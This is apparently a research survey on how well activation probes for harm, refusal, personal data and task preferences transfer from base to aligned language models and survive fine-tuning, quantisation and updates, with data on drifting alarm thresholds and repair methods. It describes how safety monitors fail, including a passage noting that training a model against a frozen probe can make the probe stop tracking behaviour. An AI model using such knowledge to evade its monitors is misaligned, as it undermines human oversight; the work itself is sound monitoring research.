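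They detected these errors by testing whether a supposedly chat-only feature also helps explain the base model's activations. For each feature, they found the multiplier β that brings β·fⱼ·dⱼ(chat) as close as possible to those activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. To determine which of the two errors had occurred, they computed the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed.

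On Gemma 2 2B, the original method found 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this test. The team then trained a crosscoder that replaces the length penalty with a fixed limit on the average number of active features per input, so a duplicate pair uses two places where one would do. This crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, and most of them passed.

Many of the remaining features relate to being a chat assistant. One is active on questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and only 16 on "When are people scared?". Others respond to false statements by the user, missing information, the limits of what the model knows, or a requested answer length. Several relate to refusal and have different triggers. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, and reached 48 on a remark about disliking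 French people but stayed at 0 on a question about building a bomb.

To check whether these features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the features' chat directions to the base model's activations at the middle layer and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the gap between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's own. Adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens measured in each answer, while adding the less specific half closed 6%. Even with every feature, the crosscoder closed only 78% of the gap on those tokens and 59% over whole answers, so it missed much of what makes the chat model different, especially later in an answer.

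About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens. Using the chat model's activations only at those tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, brought predictions at least as close to the chat model's as using the more chat-specific half of the features did. A probe that reads only the user's text could therefore miss much of the difference between the two models. Moving a base-model probe to the template tokens wouldn't solve this, because the base model may never have learned to use them.

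Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Galichin and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B, so some features that look new in the crosscoder may be ones they describe as drifting. The difference matters little in practice for training a probe on the base model, because in either case the feature is inactive on the relevant base-model examples and the probe can't learn to use it.

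### The assistant's character and preferences

Some properties belong more to the assistant character than to the text the model reads. The base model already seems to contain much of that character, but *The Assistant Axis* also reports that an aligned model's position along the assistant direction is fragile. Deliberate prompts or the natural course of some conversations can move it away from the assistant end.

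Preferences between tasks are an example of such a property. The experiment in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* repeatedly gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B two tasks and let it choose which to complete. From the choices, the experimenter estimated a score μ for each of 10,000 tasks, such that

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Mathematics and fiction scored high and harmful requests scored low. The experimenter then trained linear probes to predict the scores from activations on single tasks, and tested them on topics left out of training. The correlation with the aligned model's scores was 0.82 for a probe on the aligned model and 0.63 for a probe on the base model. A text encoder, a separate model that turns the wording of a task into a vector, reached 0.35.

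The base model's result shows that its activations carry a lot of information about what the aligned model will prefer. The experimenter trained a separate probe on each model, both with the aligned model's choices as labels, so this isn't a test of a frozen probe. The gap between 0.63 and 0.82 is also hard to interpret, because the aligned model's probe read the token that opens the model's turn, while the base model's probe read the last token of the task. Post-training may teach a model to collect information at the turn boundary, in which case the aligned model's probe would do better even if the base model had the same information spread over earlier tokens. A fairer comparison would read both models over the same task tokens.

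The gap was largest for harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding, all areas that post-training focuses on. The difference in tokens alone doesn't obviously explain that pattern, so post-training probably changed how the model represents these tasks. The base model may have predicted preferences better than the small text encoder just because, with 27 billion parameters, it represents the tasks in more detail.

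Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used a much larger encoder, and probes on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B still outperformed it. Their steering results suggest that the preference direction does more than describe the task. In Gemma, they added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Going from strongly negative to strongly positive steering raised the chance that the model chose the former task from about 1% to about 99%. Steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32, so the best layer for reading a property may not be the best for controlling it.

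The same study shows that the assistant's character changes what a probe's score means. The experimenters trained a probe on the default assistant and applied it to answers that fulfilled either a harmful request or a matching benign one. Harmful answers scored 4.52 lower than benign ones on average under the default assistant, but 1.15 higher when a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona. The text encoder's scores did not reverse. The probe seems to follow what the current character favours, so a high score doesn't mean the task is harmless.

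A base model has no default assistant and can continue a text as many different characters, so it is unclear whose preferences a probe would capture if both its activations and its labels came from the base model. Gilg and colleagues found that probes partly transfer between personas in aligned models. But the assistant's probe transferred weakly to the evil persona, with a correlation of only 0.24 with that persona's preferences.

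### Should the probe come from the aligned model?

There is a good argument for extracting a probe from the aligned model when that model's behaviour is the subject. Properties such as whether it will refuse, which task it prefers and whether an answer is sycophantic depend on what the aligned model does, so the labels must come from it. The relevant features may also be inactive in the base model, or active only at template tokens. The most direct evidence is Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment, in which features chosen on the base model largely failed to control the aligned one.

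The main counterargument is that the aligned model inherits many of its concepts from the base model. Reblitz-Richardson tracked moral directions through 25 checkpoints of OLMo 3. By the end of pre-training, their cosine with the final pre-trained version was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.757, a rotation of about 41°, and later stages barely changed it. Under the earlier rotation formula, a frozen probe would keep about 76% of its separation. A linear probe could classify moral content perfectly at every checkpoint, which also suggests that the examples were easy, perhaps because of their wording. Refusal was inherited much less, as the cosine between the aligned model's refusal direction and the base model's closest equivalent was only 0.155.

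Poor transfer can also make the models look more different than they are. Research listed by MATS, a research training programme, describes probes built as weighted sums of as few as ten activations. These probes are unaffected by linear maps and shifts of the activation space. According to the abstract, such simple transformations partly explain, in some cases, why base-model probes do badly on fine-tuned models, and the structure of the space changes less than other methods suggest.

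Even when an aligned model inherits a representation from its base model, the base model may have used it differently. The task-preference post gives two explanations for why its base-model probe worked, both consistent with the probe's correlation of 0.63. The base model may already represent what the character it is playing values, and post-training may reuse this for the assistant. Or the base model may have only descriptive features that happen to correlate with the assistant's preferences, and post-training may then make those features drive choices.

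The argument and the reply are compatible if the features come from the base model and are selected using the aligned one. Galichin and colleagues did this in their successful refusal test. Their autoencoder was never trained on the chat model, but they needed the chat model's activations to identify which of the autoencoder's 65,536 features mattered.

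## Do probes trained on the base model last longer than probes trained on the aligned model?

The published evidence doesn't settle this. One paper, still under review, concludes that base-trained probes hold up best as training continues. Most of the other evidence favours training the probe on an aligned checkpoint, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to cause most of the drop in probe performance, and a probe trained after that stage avoids it. But further fine-tuning of the aligned model often lowers such a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more, depending heavily on which property the probe detects.

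### The case for the base model

The main evidence for training probes on the base model is an anonymous paper, "The base case", which became public in October 2026 and is under review. According to its subtitle, base-trained probes "best withstand" post-training and fine-tuning. Shire and Kim report that "The base case" trained probes on the base and post-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, then applied each probe, without retraining it, to the other checkpoints and to further fine-tunes of the final checkpoint.

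This design suits the question well because base-trained and aligned-trained probes are tested on the same fine-tuned models. Shire and Kim also report that the probes kept ranking prompts well while their thresholds drifted. They report no AUCs for the two kinds of probe, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

"Best withstand" could mean losing the least performance after fine-tuning or performing best afterward. Suppose a base-trained probe's AUC on the aligned model falls from 0.90 to 0.89 after a customer fine-tunes that model, while an aligned-trained probe's AUC falls from 0.94 to 0.90. The base-trained probe has lost less, but the aligned-trained probe still works better. An average over all checkpoints could also mislead, because it would penalize the aligned-trained probe for any failure on the base model, where few people would use it.

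A base-trained probe might lose less because it can't rely much on features that were weak or absent in the base model. Post-training strengthens some of these features, such as the refusal signal at the end of the chat template. An aligned-trained probe can use them, but later fine-tuning may weaken them again. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess because Shire and Kim's summary of the paper doesn't give a cause.

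"The base case" also finds that a probe's threshold drifts less when the update starts from a post-trained checkpoint than when it starts from the base model, which favours aligned checkpoints. Both results can be true, but every model that people use comes after the larger change, so a base-trained probe has to keep working through it.

### Most of the loss comes at supervised fine-tuning

Another anonymous paper under review, "Fighting the drift: Probe transfer across post-training stages", looked at when the loss occurs. According to Shire and Kim, it compared frozen probes with probes refitted at each of the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage.

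Shire and Kim's results for harm probes on OLMo 2 7B show a similar pattern. The table gives AUCs on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Probe trained on | AUC on the same model | AUC on the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.973 | 0.976 (SFT) |
| SFT | 0.986 | 0.986 (DPO) |
| DPO | 0.986 | 0.986 (final) |

On the SFT model, the base-trained probe ranked 2.4% of harmful-harmless pairs wrongly, while the SFT model's own probe ranked 1.4% wrongly. On the DPO model, one stage later, the SFT-trained probe did as well as a probe trained on that model. In Tulu 3 8B, another model with public intermediate checkpoints, the SFT-trained probe was only 0.001 behind. The first comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the base model read raw text, the SFT model read its chat template, and the two probes used different layers.

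Harm probes trained on aligned models also kept working on new releases. When Shire and Kim moved them from one instruction-tuned version to the next in the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen and Phi-3 families, AUC fell by at most 0.0043. Their base-trained probes had transferred about as well to the corresponding instruct models. So official updates have little effect on how well either kind of probe ranks harmful prompts. The aligned-trained probe's main advantage is its higher starting score.

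Wu and Wei's truth probes show the same advantage at the start. On OLMo-3 7B and 32B, probes fitted on the post-trained versions had lower error than probes fitted on the base model at every number of training labels. Error had also fallen during the 7B model's pre-training, from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model. But a new probe was fitted on each checkpoint, so these results show that the signal became easier to read but don't show whether an earlier probe could still read it.

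Other properties also change most in the first stage of post-training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) studied whether OLMo-2-7B keeps track of information given earlier in a prompt, and whether a probe can recover it. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off. The model itself failed to recall the information in 194 of 400 cases before SFT, 58 after SFT, and 48 by the end of post-training. The near-identical evaluation-awareness directions in OLMo's three post-trained checkpoints also fit this pattern.

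This evidence suggests that the SFT checkpoint, if the developer releases it, is a good place to train a probe that has to keep working through the rest of post-training. But customers also fine-tune finished models for their own purposes, and that can degrade a probe more than the developer's preference training does.

### What further fine-tuning does to an aligned-model probe

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, by Evan Duan, tested frozen probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under twelve updates. The paper calls these starting models "base" models, but it did not test any probes trained on a model before post-training, so its results only cover how long aligned-model probes last.

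Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to make it cheaper to run. The other seven involved low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W' = W + BA

In this study B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, so together they have far fewer numbers to train than W. Duan trained three of these additions, called adapters: one on general instructions, one on safety behaviour and one on removing personal data from text. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate add-on and after merging it into W. The seventh update was QLoRA, which trains the adapter on top of a quantised model, here on safety data.

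The four types of probe, for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusal, were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. Duan fitted each type at six layers, on five random subsets of the training data. A "cell" is one combination of model, probe type, update, layer and subset. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 cells in the full design. The rest are missing because Gemma lacked public versions for three of the quantisation methods.

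| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantisation | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

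Quantisation did almost no harm, probably because its designers try to keep the model's outputs the same. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* reports a similar result, with quantisation changing the separation between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's concept classes by at most 4.4%. Fine-tuning is not constrained to preserve outputs, and it caused 752 of the 768 large drops that Duan recorded.

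The percentages are less precise than they look, because the cells are not independent. They include the same probe at different layers and with overlapping training data. Separate and merged LoRA are the same adapters run in two ways, and nearly the same cells failed in both. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells in the table come from only four adapters in each of two models. Retraining the safety adapter with other random seeds gave similar results, but that doesn't show whether other fine-tuning data would too.

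### Which aligned-model probes last

The probe types differed widely. These figures combine quantisation and fine-tuning.

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

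Including the quantised models makes the probes look more durable than they are after fine-tuning. Quantisation produced only 16 large drops in total, so the share of fine-tuning cells with a large drop must be between 82% and 86% for personal data, 50% and 54% for harmfulness, and 8% and 12% for refusal. A median can also hide losses at strict thresholds. For harmfulness, the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

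Duan's refusal probe was trained to separate XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones, not to predict whether the model refused. This makes it closer to Tsatsos's harm probes than to a refusal detector, so its stability doesn't necessarily contradict the large changes in refusal directions that Du and colleagues found. Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour need not make the corresponding probe fail, but the experiment doesn't show this for refusal. It does suggest that some harm probes last well, at least on XSTest, though the estimate is noisy because the test set has only about 135 prompts.

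The personal-data probe had to detect concrete details, such as those that identify a person, in otherwise similar text. Duan suggests that such fine-grained information may lie along directions in which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning could easily displace these directions. Some of the fine-tuning may also have directly changed how the models handle personal data. That can't fully explain the decline, because in a smaller set of repair tests the probe's AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates, including safety training. This probe also started at only 0.848, so a smaller fall was enough to bring it below 0.70.

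The information the probes relied on had usually survived the update. Across 42 cells, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Probes that read the model's response lost more AUC than probes that read the prompt (about 0.08 versus 0.03), though this comparison covers only 12 cells.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail before measuring them on the updated model, using facts such as the type of update, the layer and how far apart the classes were originally. For a type of update missing from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup table. Using the predictor to choose which 30% of the cells to recheck would have caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops. It did little better than the lookup table on a model missing from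 its training data, and the study covered only two models, so the predictor is better suited to deciding what to recheck first than what to skip.

All these updates changed the probe's accuracy by accident. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) and *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* both found that when developers instead train a model to lower a frozen probe's score, the score can stop tracking the behaviour altogether.

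### Does a base-trained probe do better under the same kind of fine-tuning?

Shire and Kim ran a similar test starting from a real base model, and their results seem at first to favour base training. They trained harm probes on the base version of Mistral 7B, then fine-tuned the model with rank-16 LoRA on each of three datasets, two of them about safety, for 25, 100 or 400 steps. Across the nine runs, the median change in AUC was about −0.009 and the worst was −0.047. No run crossed the 0.05 threshold that about half of Duan's harmfulness cells crossed after fine-tuning.

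The two studies differ in too many other ways to credit the base model with this. They used different models and data. Shire and Kim report the layer that worked best on the original model, while Duan includes six fixed layers regardless of how well they worked. In these runs, the fine-tuned model was also still close to a base model, so the probe was never tested after full post-training.

The choice of token probably explains much of the difference. Shire and Kim averaged over every token of the prompt, while Duan read only the last token of the chat template, where an aligned model prepares its answer. Laubrock's authorship probes were much less stable at that position than over the text. In four of six model families, on at least one set of texts, even probes fitted and tested on the same model decoded authorship less well there after post-training. A base-trained probe that reads the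 request might therefore outlast an aligned-trained probe that reads the template because of the token position rather than the model it was trained on.

A fair test would train both probes on the same prompts, tokens and layer, and apply them to the same fine-tunes of the aligned model. "The base case" comes closest to this design, though reviewers have yet to check its results.

### Realigning a probe without new labels

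When a frozen probe stops working but the new model's activations still contain the information it detects, the builder can sometimes repair it without labelling any data. The builder translates the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates, where the probe still works. This applies to both base-trained and aligned-trained probes.

The builder first runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and records the activations at the probe's layer. Each prompt i then gives a pair, hᵢ from the old model and hᵢ' from the new one. Next, the builder looks for a matrix A that turns each hᵢ' into something close to hᵢ. One way is ridge regression, which minimises

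Σᵢ ‖A hᵢ' − hᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²

The second term penalises large entries in A. The penalty matters because, for activations with 3,584 entries, A has about 12.8 million, and a few thousand prompts don't determine them all. The Procrustes method instead drops the penalty and allows only rotations and reflections. Shire and Kim tried both methods, and note that Duan doesn't say how the map in that study was fitted.

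For each new prompt, the system then computes the activation h' in the updated model, maps it to A h' and applies the old probe:

s = w·(A h') + b = (Aᵀw)·h' + b

In the second form, realignment is equivalent to using a new linear probe on the updated model, with weights Aᵀw. Once the builder has computed these weights, running the repaired probe takes no more compute than running the old one.

In the earlier toy example, the probe with w = (0.8, −0.4) and b = −0.9 gave the activation (3, 1) a score of 1.1. Suppose fine-tuning rotates every activation by 90°, which turns (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The frozen probe now gives a score of −0.8 − 1.2 − 0.9 = −2.9, so it classifies a harmful prompt as harmless. The map that undoes the rotation changes the probe's weights to (0.4, 0.8), which brings the score back to −0.4 + 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.1.

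Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, using separate prompts to fit the maps. In 105 of them the probe didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but recovery was usually much better than it required. The personal-data probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the harmfulness probes to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the gains came from matching the two models.

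Shire and Kim report less favourable results in "Fighting the drift". Realignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but sometimes fell short of it and sometimes did worse than leaving the probe unchanged. One possible reason is that the map, like a sparse autoencoder, is fitted to reproduce the whole activation, so it can be accurate overall but poorly reproduce a low-variance direction that the probe depends on. The change between two models may also be nonlinear, in which case no matrix would undo it completely.

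A recovered AUC doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still gives the intended false-positive rate, and in Shire and Kim's tests it often didn't.

Realignment also needs the old model's activations on the prompts, so the builder has to keep either those activations or the model itself. A builder who still has the original labelled prompts can usually refit the probe on the new model instead, which takes about as much computation and doesn't depend on the quality of a map. Realignment is more useful when the labels are no longer available, or when many probes read the same layer and one map can repair them all.

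## Does an alarm threshold set on one model hold on its successor?

An alarm threshold set on one model often doesn't hold on its successor. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and applied them unchanged to updated models. In 11 of 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, although AUC barely changed. The usual repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold from their scores.

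### Why AUC misses the problem

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 on harmless prompts, mean 3 on harmful prompts, and standard deviation 1 on both. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones.

An update now adds 1 to every score. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.98. But a harmless prompt now triggers the alarm if its score is at least 1.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, and about 9% of them are that high. Detection also rises, from 75% to 95%. In 10,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful, the filter catches 20 more harmful prompts and raises about 810 more false alarms. If the update had subtracted 1 instead, false alarms would almost disappear, but detection would fall to 37%, again with no change in AUC.

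AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation, not just a uniform shift, leaves it unchanged, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) sets out formally. But most such transformations move scores across a fixed threshold.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) used artificial scores to compare the effects of shifting the scores and weakening the signal. A pure shift left AUC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, close to guessing. Weakening the signal lowered AUC by up to 0.13. Because Varshney constructed both changes, the experiment shows what each measure can detect, but not how often real updates cause either problem.

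### Mean and spread

For normally distributed scores, the false-positive rate at a threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores on the new model, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A larger spread can do as much damage as a shift. If an update multiplies every score in the example by 1.5, μ stays at 0 but σ becomes 1.5, and the rate rises to 6%.

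The formula also implies that an upward shift in scores multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the target rate is lower. Adding 1 to every score multiplies a rate of 5% by about 5, 1% by about 9 and 0.1% by about 18.

Real scores aren't exactly normal, so Shire and Kim's two-moment model keeps the shape of the old distribution. It takes each harmless prompt's old score s, adjusts it to the new mean and spread,

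s' = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many adjusted scores reach T. Here μ₀ and σ₀ describe the scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the scores after it. In 63 combinations of update and layer for which Shire and Kim had recorded their predictions in advance, the model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cases. Many of those rates had hardly moved, which makes them easy to predict. In the 22 that had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model succeeded in 17, while a version that allowed only for the shift succeeded in 9. So updates change the spread of the scores as well as their average. The model needs the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it predicts, so it explains the change after the fact and can't forecast it.

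### What happened in 16 model updates

The 18 tests cover 16 public updates, two of which were tested on two datasets. For each test, Shire and Kim trained harm probes on the older model and set the threshold on harmless prompts that the probes hadn't seen. They measured false positives on other harmless prompts before and after the update. They called a filter too strict after the update ("failing closed") if its false-positive rate had at least doubled, and too lax ("failing open") if the rate had fallen to half or less.

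In the first phase, every update started from a base model. Most of these tests used Aegis 2.0, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, and two used WildGuardMix.

| Update from base model | Dataset | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | −0.0058 |
| Mistral 7B to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | −0.0039 |
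| Gemma 2 9B to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | +0.0014 |
| Llama 3 8B to instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 42.0% → 54.1% | +0.0048 |
| Llama 3 8B to instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6% → 79.8% | +0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 41.1% → 53.5% | +0.0042 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | +0.0040 |
| OLMo 2 7B to instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 38.0% → 57.0% | +0.0043 |
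| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B (both base) | Aegis | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | −0.0002 |

The filter became too strict in eight of the nine tests. In the worst case, Mistral on Aegis, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio of 17.4 is a little higher than the ratio of these two averages because it is the average of the ratios from 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts.) AUC fell by only 0.0058 after this update, yet that was the largest change in all 18 tests. The filter also caught twice as many harmful prompts, so someone who looked only at detection would have thought it had improved.

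The damage was worse on harmless prompts that sound harmful. At one middle layer of Mistral, the probe flagged 48.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5.3%.

Qwen2.5-7B is the exception. Its false-positive rate was stable by Shire and Kim's definition, but it still rose by 58%. At about 3 of the 15 layers tested, the rate at least doubled or halved, so the old threshold isn't safe to keep even for Qwen.

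The second phase began mostly from aligned models and used only WildGuardMix.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | −0.0043 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | −0.0006 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | −0.0040 |
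| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | −0.0010 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.0030 |
| Four later training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 | 0.78 to 1.06 | 83% → 78% to 84% | −0.0007 to +0.0004 |

The filter became too strict in two tests and too lax in one. The failure after the Mistral update is more dangerous because the filter's detection rate fell by half while it raised fewer alarms, and few users complain about missed alarms.

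None of the 18 probes had failed by the AUC criteria in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. A general measure of how similar two models' activations are was no more informative. It was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

The count of 11 failures is approximate. Shire and Kim chose the factor of two after seeing some results, and in four of the ten tests where the filter became too strict, the range over random divisions of the prompts includes 2. The count also depends on the target false-positive rate. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, only six tests failed, as the formula would suggest. In the other five of the original 11, the update still multiplied the false-positive rate by 1.6 to 1.8, and in most of the Aegis tests a miss was easier to distinguish from sampling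 noise at the 5% target. Nonlinear probes can have the same problem. A small neural network reading the same activations had at least twice as many false positives after the update in seven of the nine first-phase tests.

### Why the two phases can't be compared

The difference between eight failures in nine tests and three in nine might suggest that thresholds break during post-training and hold afterwards. "The base case" found that thresholds drift less when the update starts from an aligned model, and the small changes in the later OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 steps are consistent with that.

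But Shire and Kim's two phases differ in too many other ways to confirm it. In the first phase, both models received raw text, and the probe averaged over every token. In the second, aligned models received text in their chat templates, and the probe averaged over only the user's message. Most of the datasets also differ, and only the second phase used a rule fixed in advance to select its updates.

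The format matters even within the second phase. Both updates that made the filter too strict also changed the text around the user's message. Llama 3.1's template adds a default system prompt, and the OLMo 2 base model read raw text while its SFT version read a template. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read the last template token, the filter became too lax in three of the nine tests and too strict in none. Those probes sometimes used different layers as well, so the token alone may not explain the difference. Still, the same update can evidently increase false positives for one probe and reduce them for another.

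### What fine-tuning data does to the threshold

The fine-tuned versions of the Mistral 7B base model, whose AUC had changed little, allow a more controlled comparison. After 25 training steps on Alpaca's general instructions, the false-positive rate was typically off its target by a factor of about 1.6 across the layers. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was typically off by a factor of about 10, and at the worst layer it was 21 times the target. More training didn't increase the error, which was largest at 25 steps with both datasets.

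This can happen even when activations move almost perpendicular to the probe's direction. At one layer, safety training moved the average harmless activation by 51 units, with each coordinate measured in its own standard deviations. The cosine between this movement and the probe's direction was only 0.04, but 4% of 51 is still a shift of about 2 units along the direction that determines the score. General training moved the average by 29 units with a cosine of about −0.001, which barely affects the score.

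Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. If so, safety training, which a safety update probably includes, is the kind of training most likely to cause many false alarms in a filter that keeps its old threshold. They ran each setting only once, on one model, so the experiment needs repeating.

### Resetting the threshold

To repair the threshold, the builder leaves the probe unchanged and runs stored harmless prompts through the new model. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the builder sets the new threshold so that it flags only the ten highest scores. This requires no new labels, but the builder must have kept the prompts and not just their old scores, because the prompts have to be scored again on the new model.

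In the nine first-phase tests, resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection didn't always return to its pre-update level. For Mistral on Aegis, the filter caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% once the threshold was reset. The apparent improvement under the old threshold came entirely from flagging more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. In most of the other tests, detection after the reset stayed close to its earlier level or rose.

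How much accuracy a new threshold can recover depends on what caused the loss. In Varshney's artificial data, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to a weaker signal. A weaker signal makes the harmful and harmless scores overlap more, so no threshold can separate them as well as before.

The reset also needs enough prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number n needed to estimate a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence:

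n ≈ 4/(r²p)

Resetting a threshold to a 1% false-positive rate takes 1,600 prompts for an error of ±50% of that rate, 6,400 for ±25% and 40,000 for ±10%. With 1,000 prompts the error is about ±63%, so the true rate after a single reset could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Shire and Kim's results look more precise because they average over many random divisions of the prompts. Berlin recommends recalibrating at every release so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate, but tested the method on credit-card fraud, not on probes.

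The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless prompts that the filter will receive. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which covers AI agents, guarantees a false-alarm rate only if the calibration and deployment cases are independent and come from the same distribution. "The base case" likewise found that resetting the threshold on a different population left the false-alarm rate off target. For example, a threshold set on ordinary instructions would be too low for a service whose users often ask harmless questions about crime or medicine.

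Live traffic matches the prompts a probe will score, but it contains an unknown share of harmful ones. Shire and Kim tried setting the new model's threshold at the same rank among unlabelled traffic scores as the old model's. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts took up the top ranks and raised the threshold, so detection fell to between 20% and 32%. Setting the threshold on prompts known to be harmless avoids this problem.

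A builder can use the same stored prompts to check whether a reset is needed. Shire and Kim put the old and new means and standard deviations into the normal formula and raised a warning if the estimated rate had doubled or halved. Across 156 combinations of first-phase test and layer, this check caught 91.8% of the real failures and gave no warning in 89.8% of the other cases. Counting the stored prompts above the old threshold did about as well. A rule based on the AUC criteria caught 1.9% of the failures.

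### Why realignment isn't enough

Mapping the new model's activations back to the old model's coordinates can restore a probe's ranking, but it often leaves the false-positive rate wrong. Shire and Kim tested this on the nine tests in each phase and on nine fine-tuned models. AUC stayed high throughout, but with the ridge map the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, including six updates where the old threshold had worked well without repair. With the Procrustes map, which only rotates and reflects, it was off by that much in 13 cases.

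One reason may be that penalised regression tends to produce predictions that vary less than its targets. If the mapped scores in the earlier example kept their mean and order but had only 80% of the original spread, the AUC would be unchanged and the false-positive rate would fall from 1% to about 0.2%. Reduced spread can't be the full explanation, because the two-moment model, which allows for any change in spread, predicted the realigned rate well in only about 60% of the ridge cases in the two main phases, compared with every Procrustes case. The ridge map therefore seems to change the shape of the distribution near the threshold as well.

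Whatever the cause, a builder who realigns a probe should also run the stored harmless prompts through the map and use the resulting scores to set a new threshold.

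## How should a probe be tested on the aligned model?

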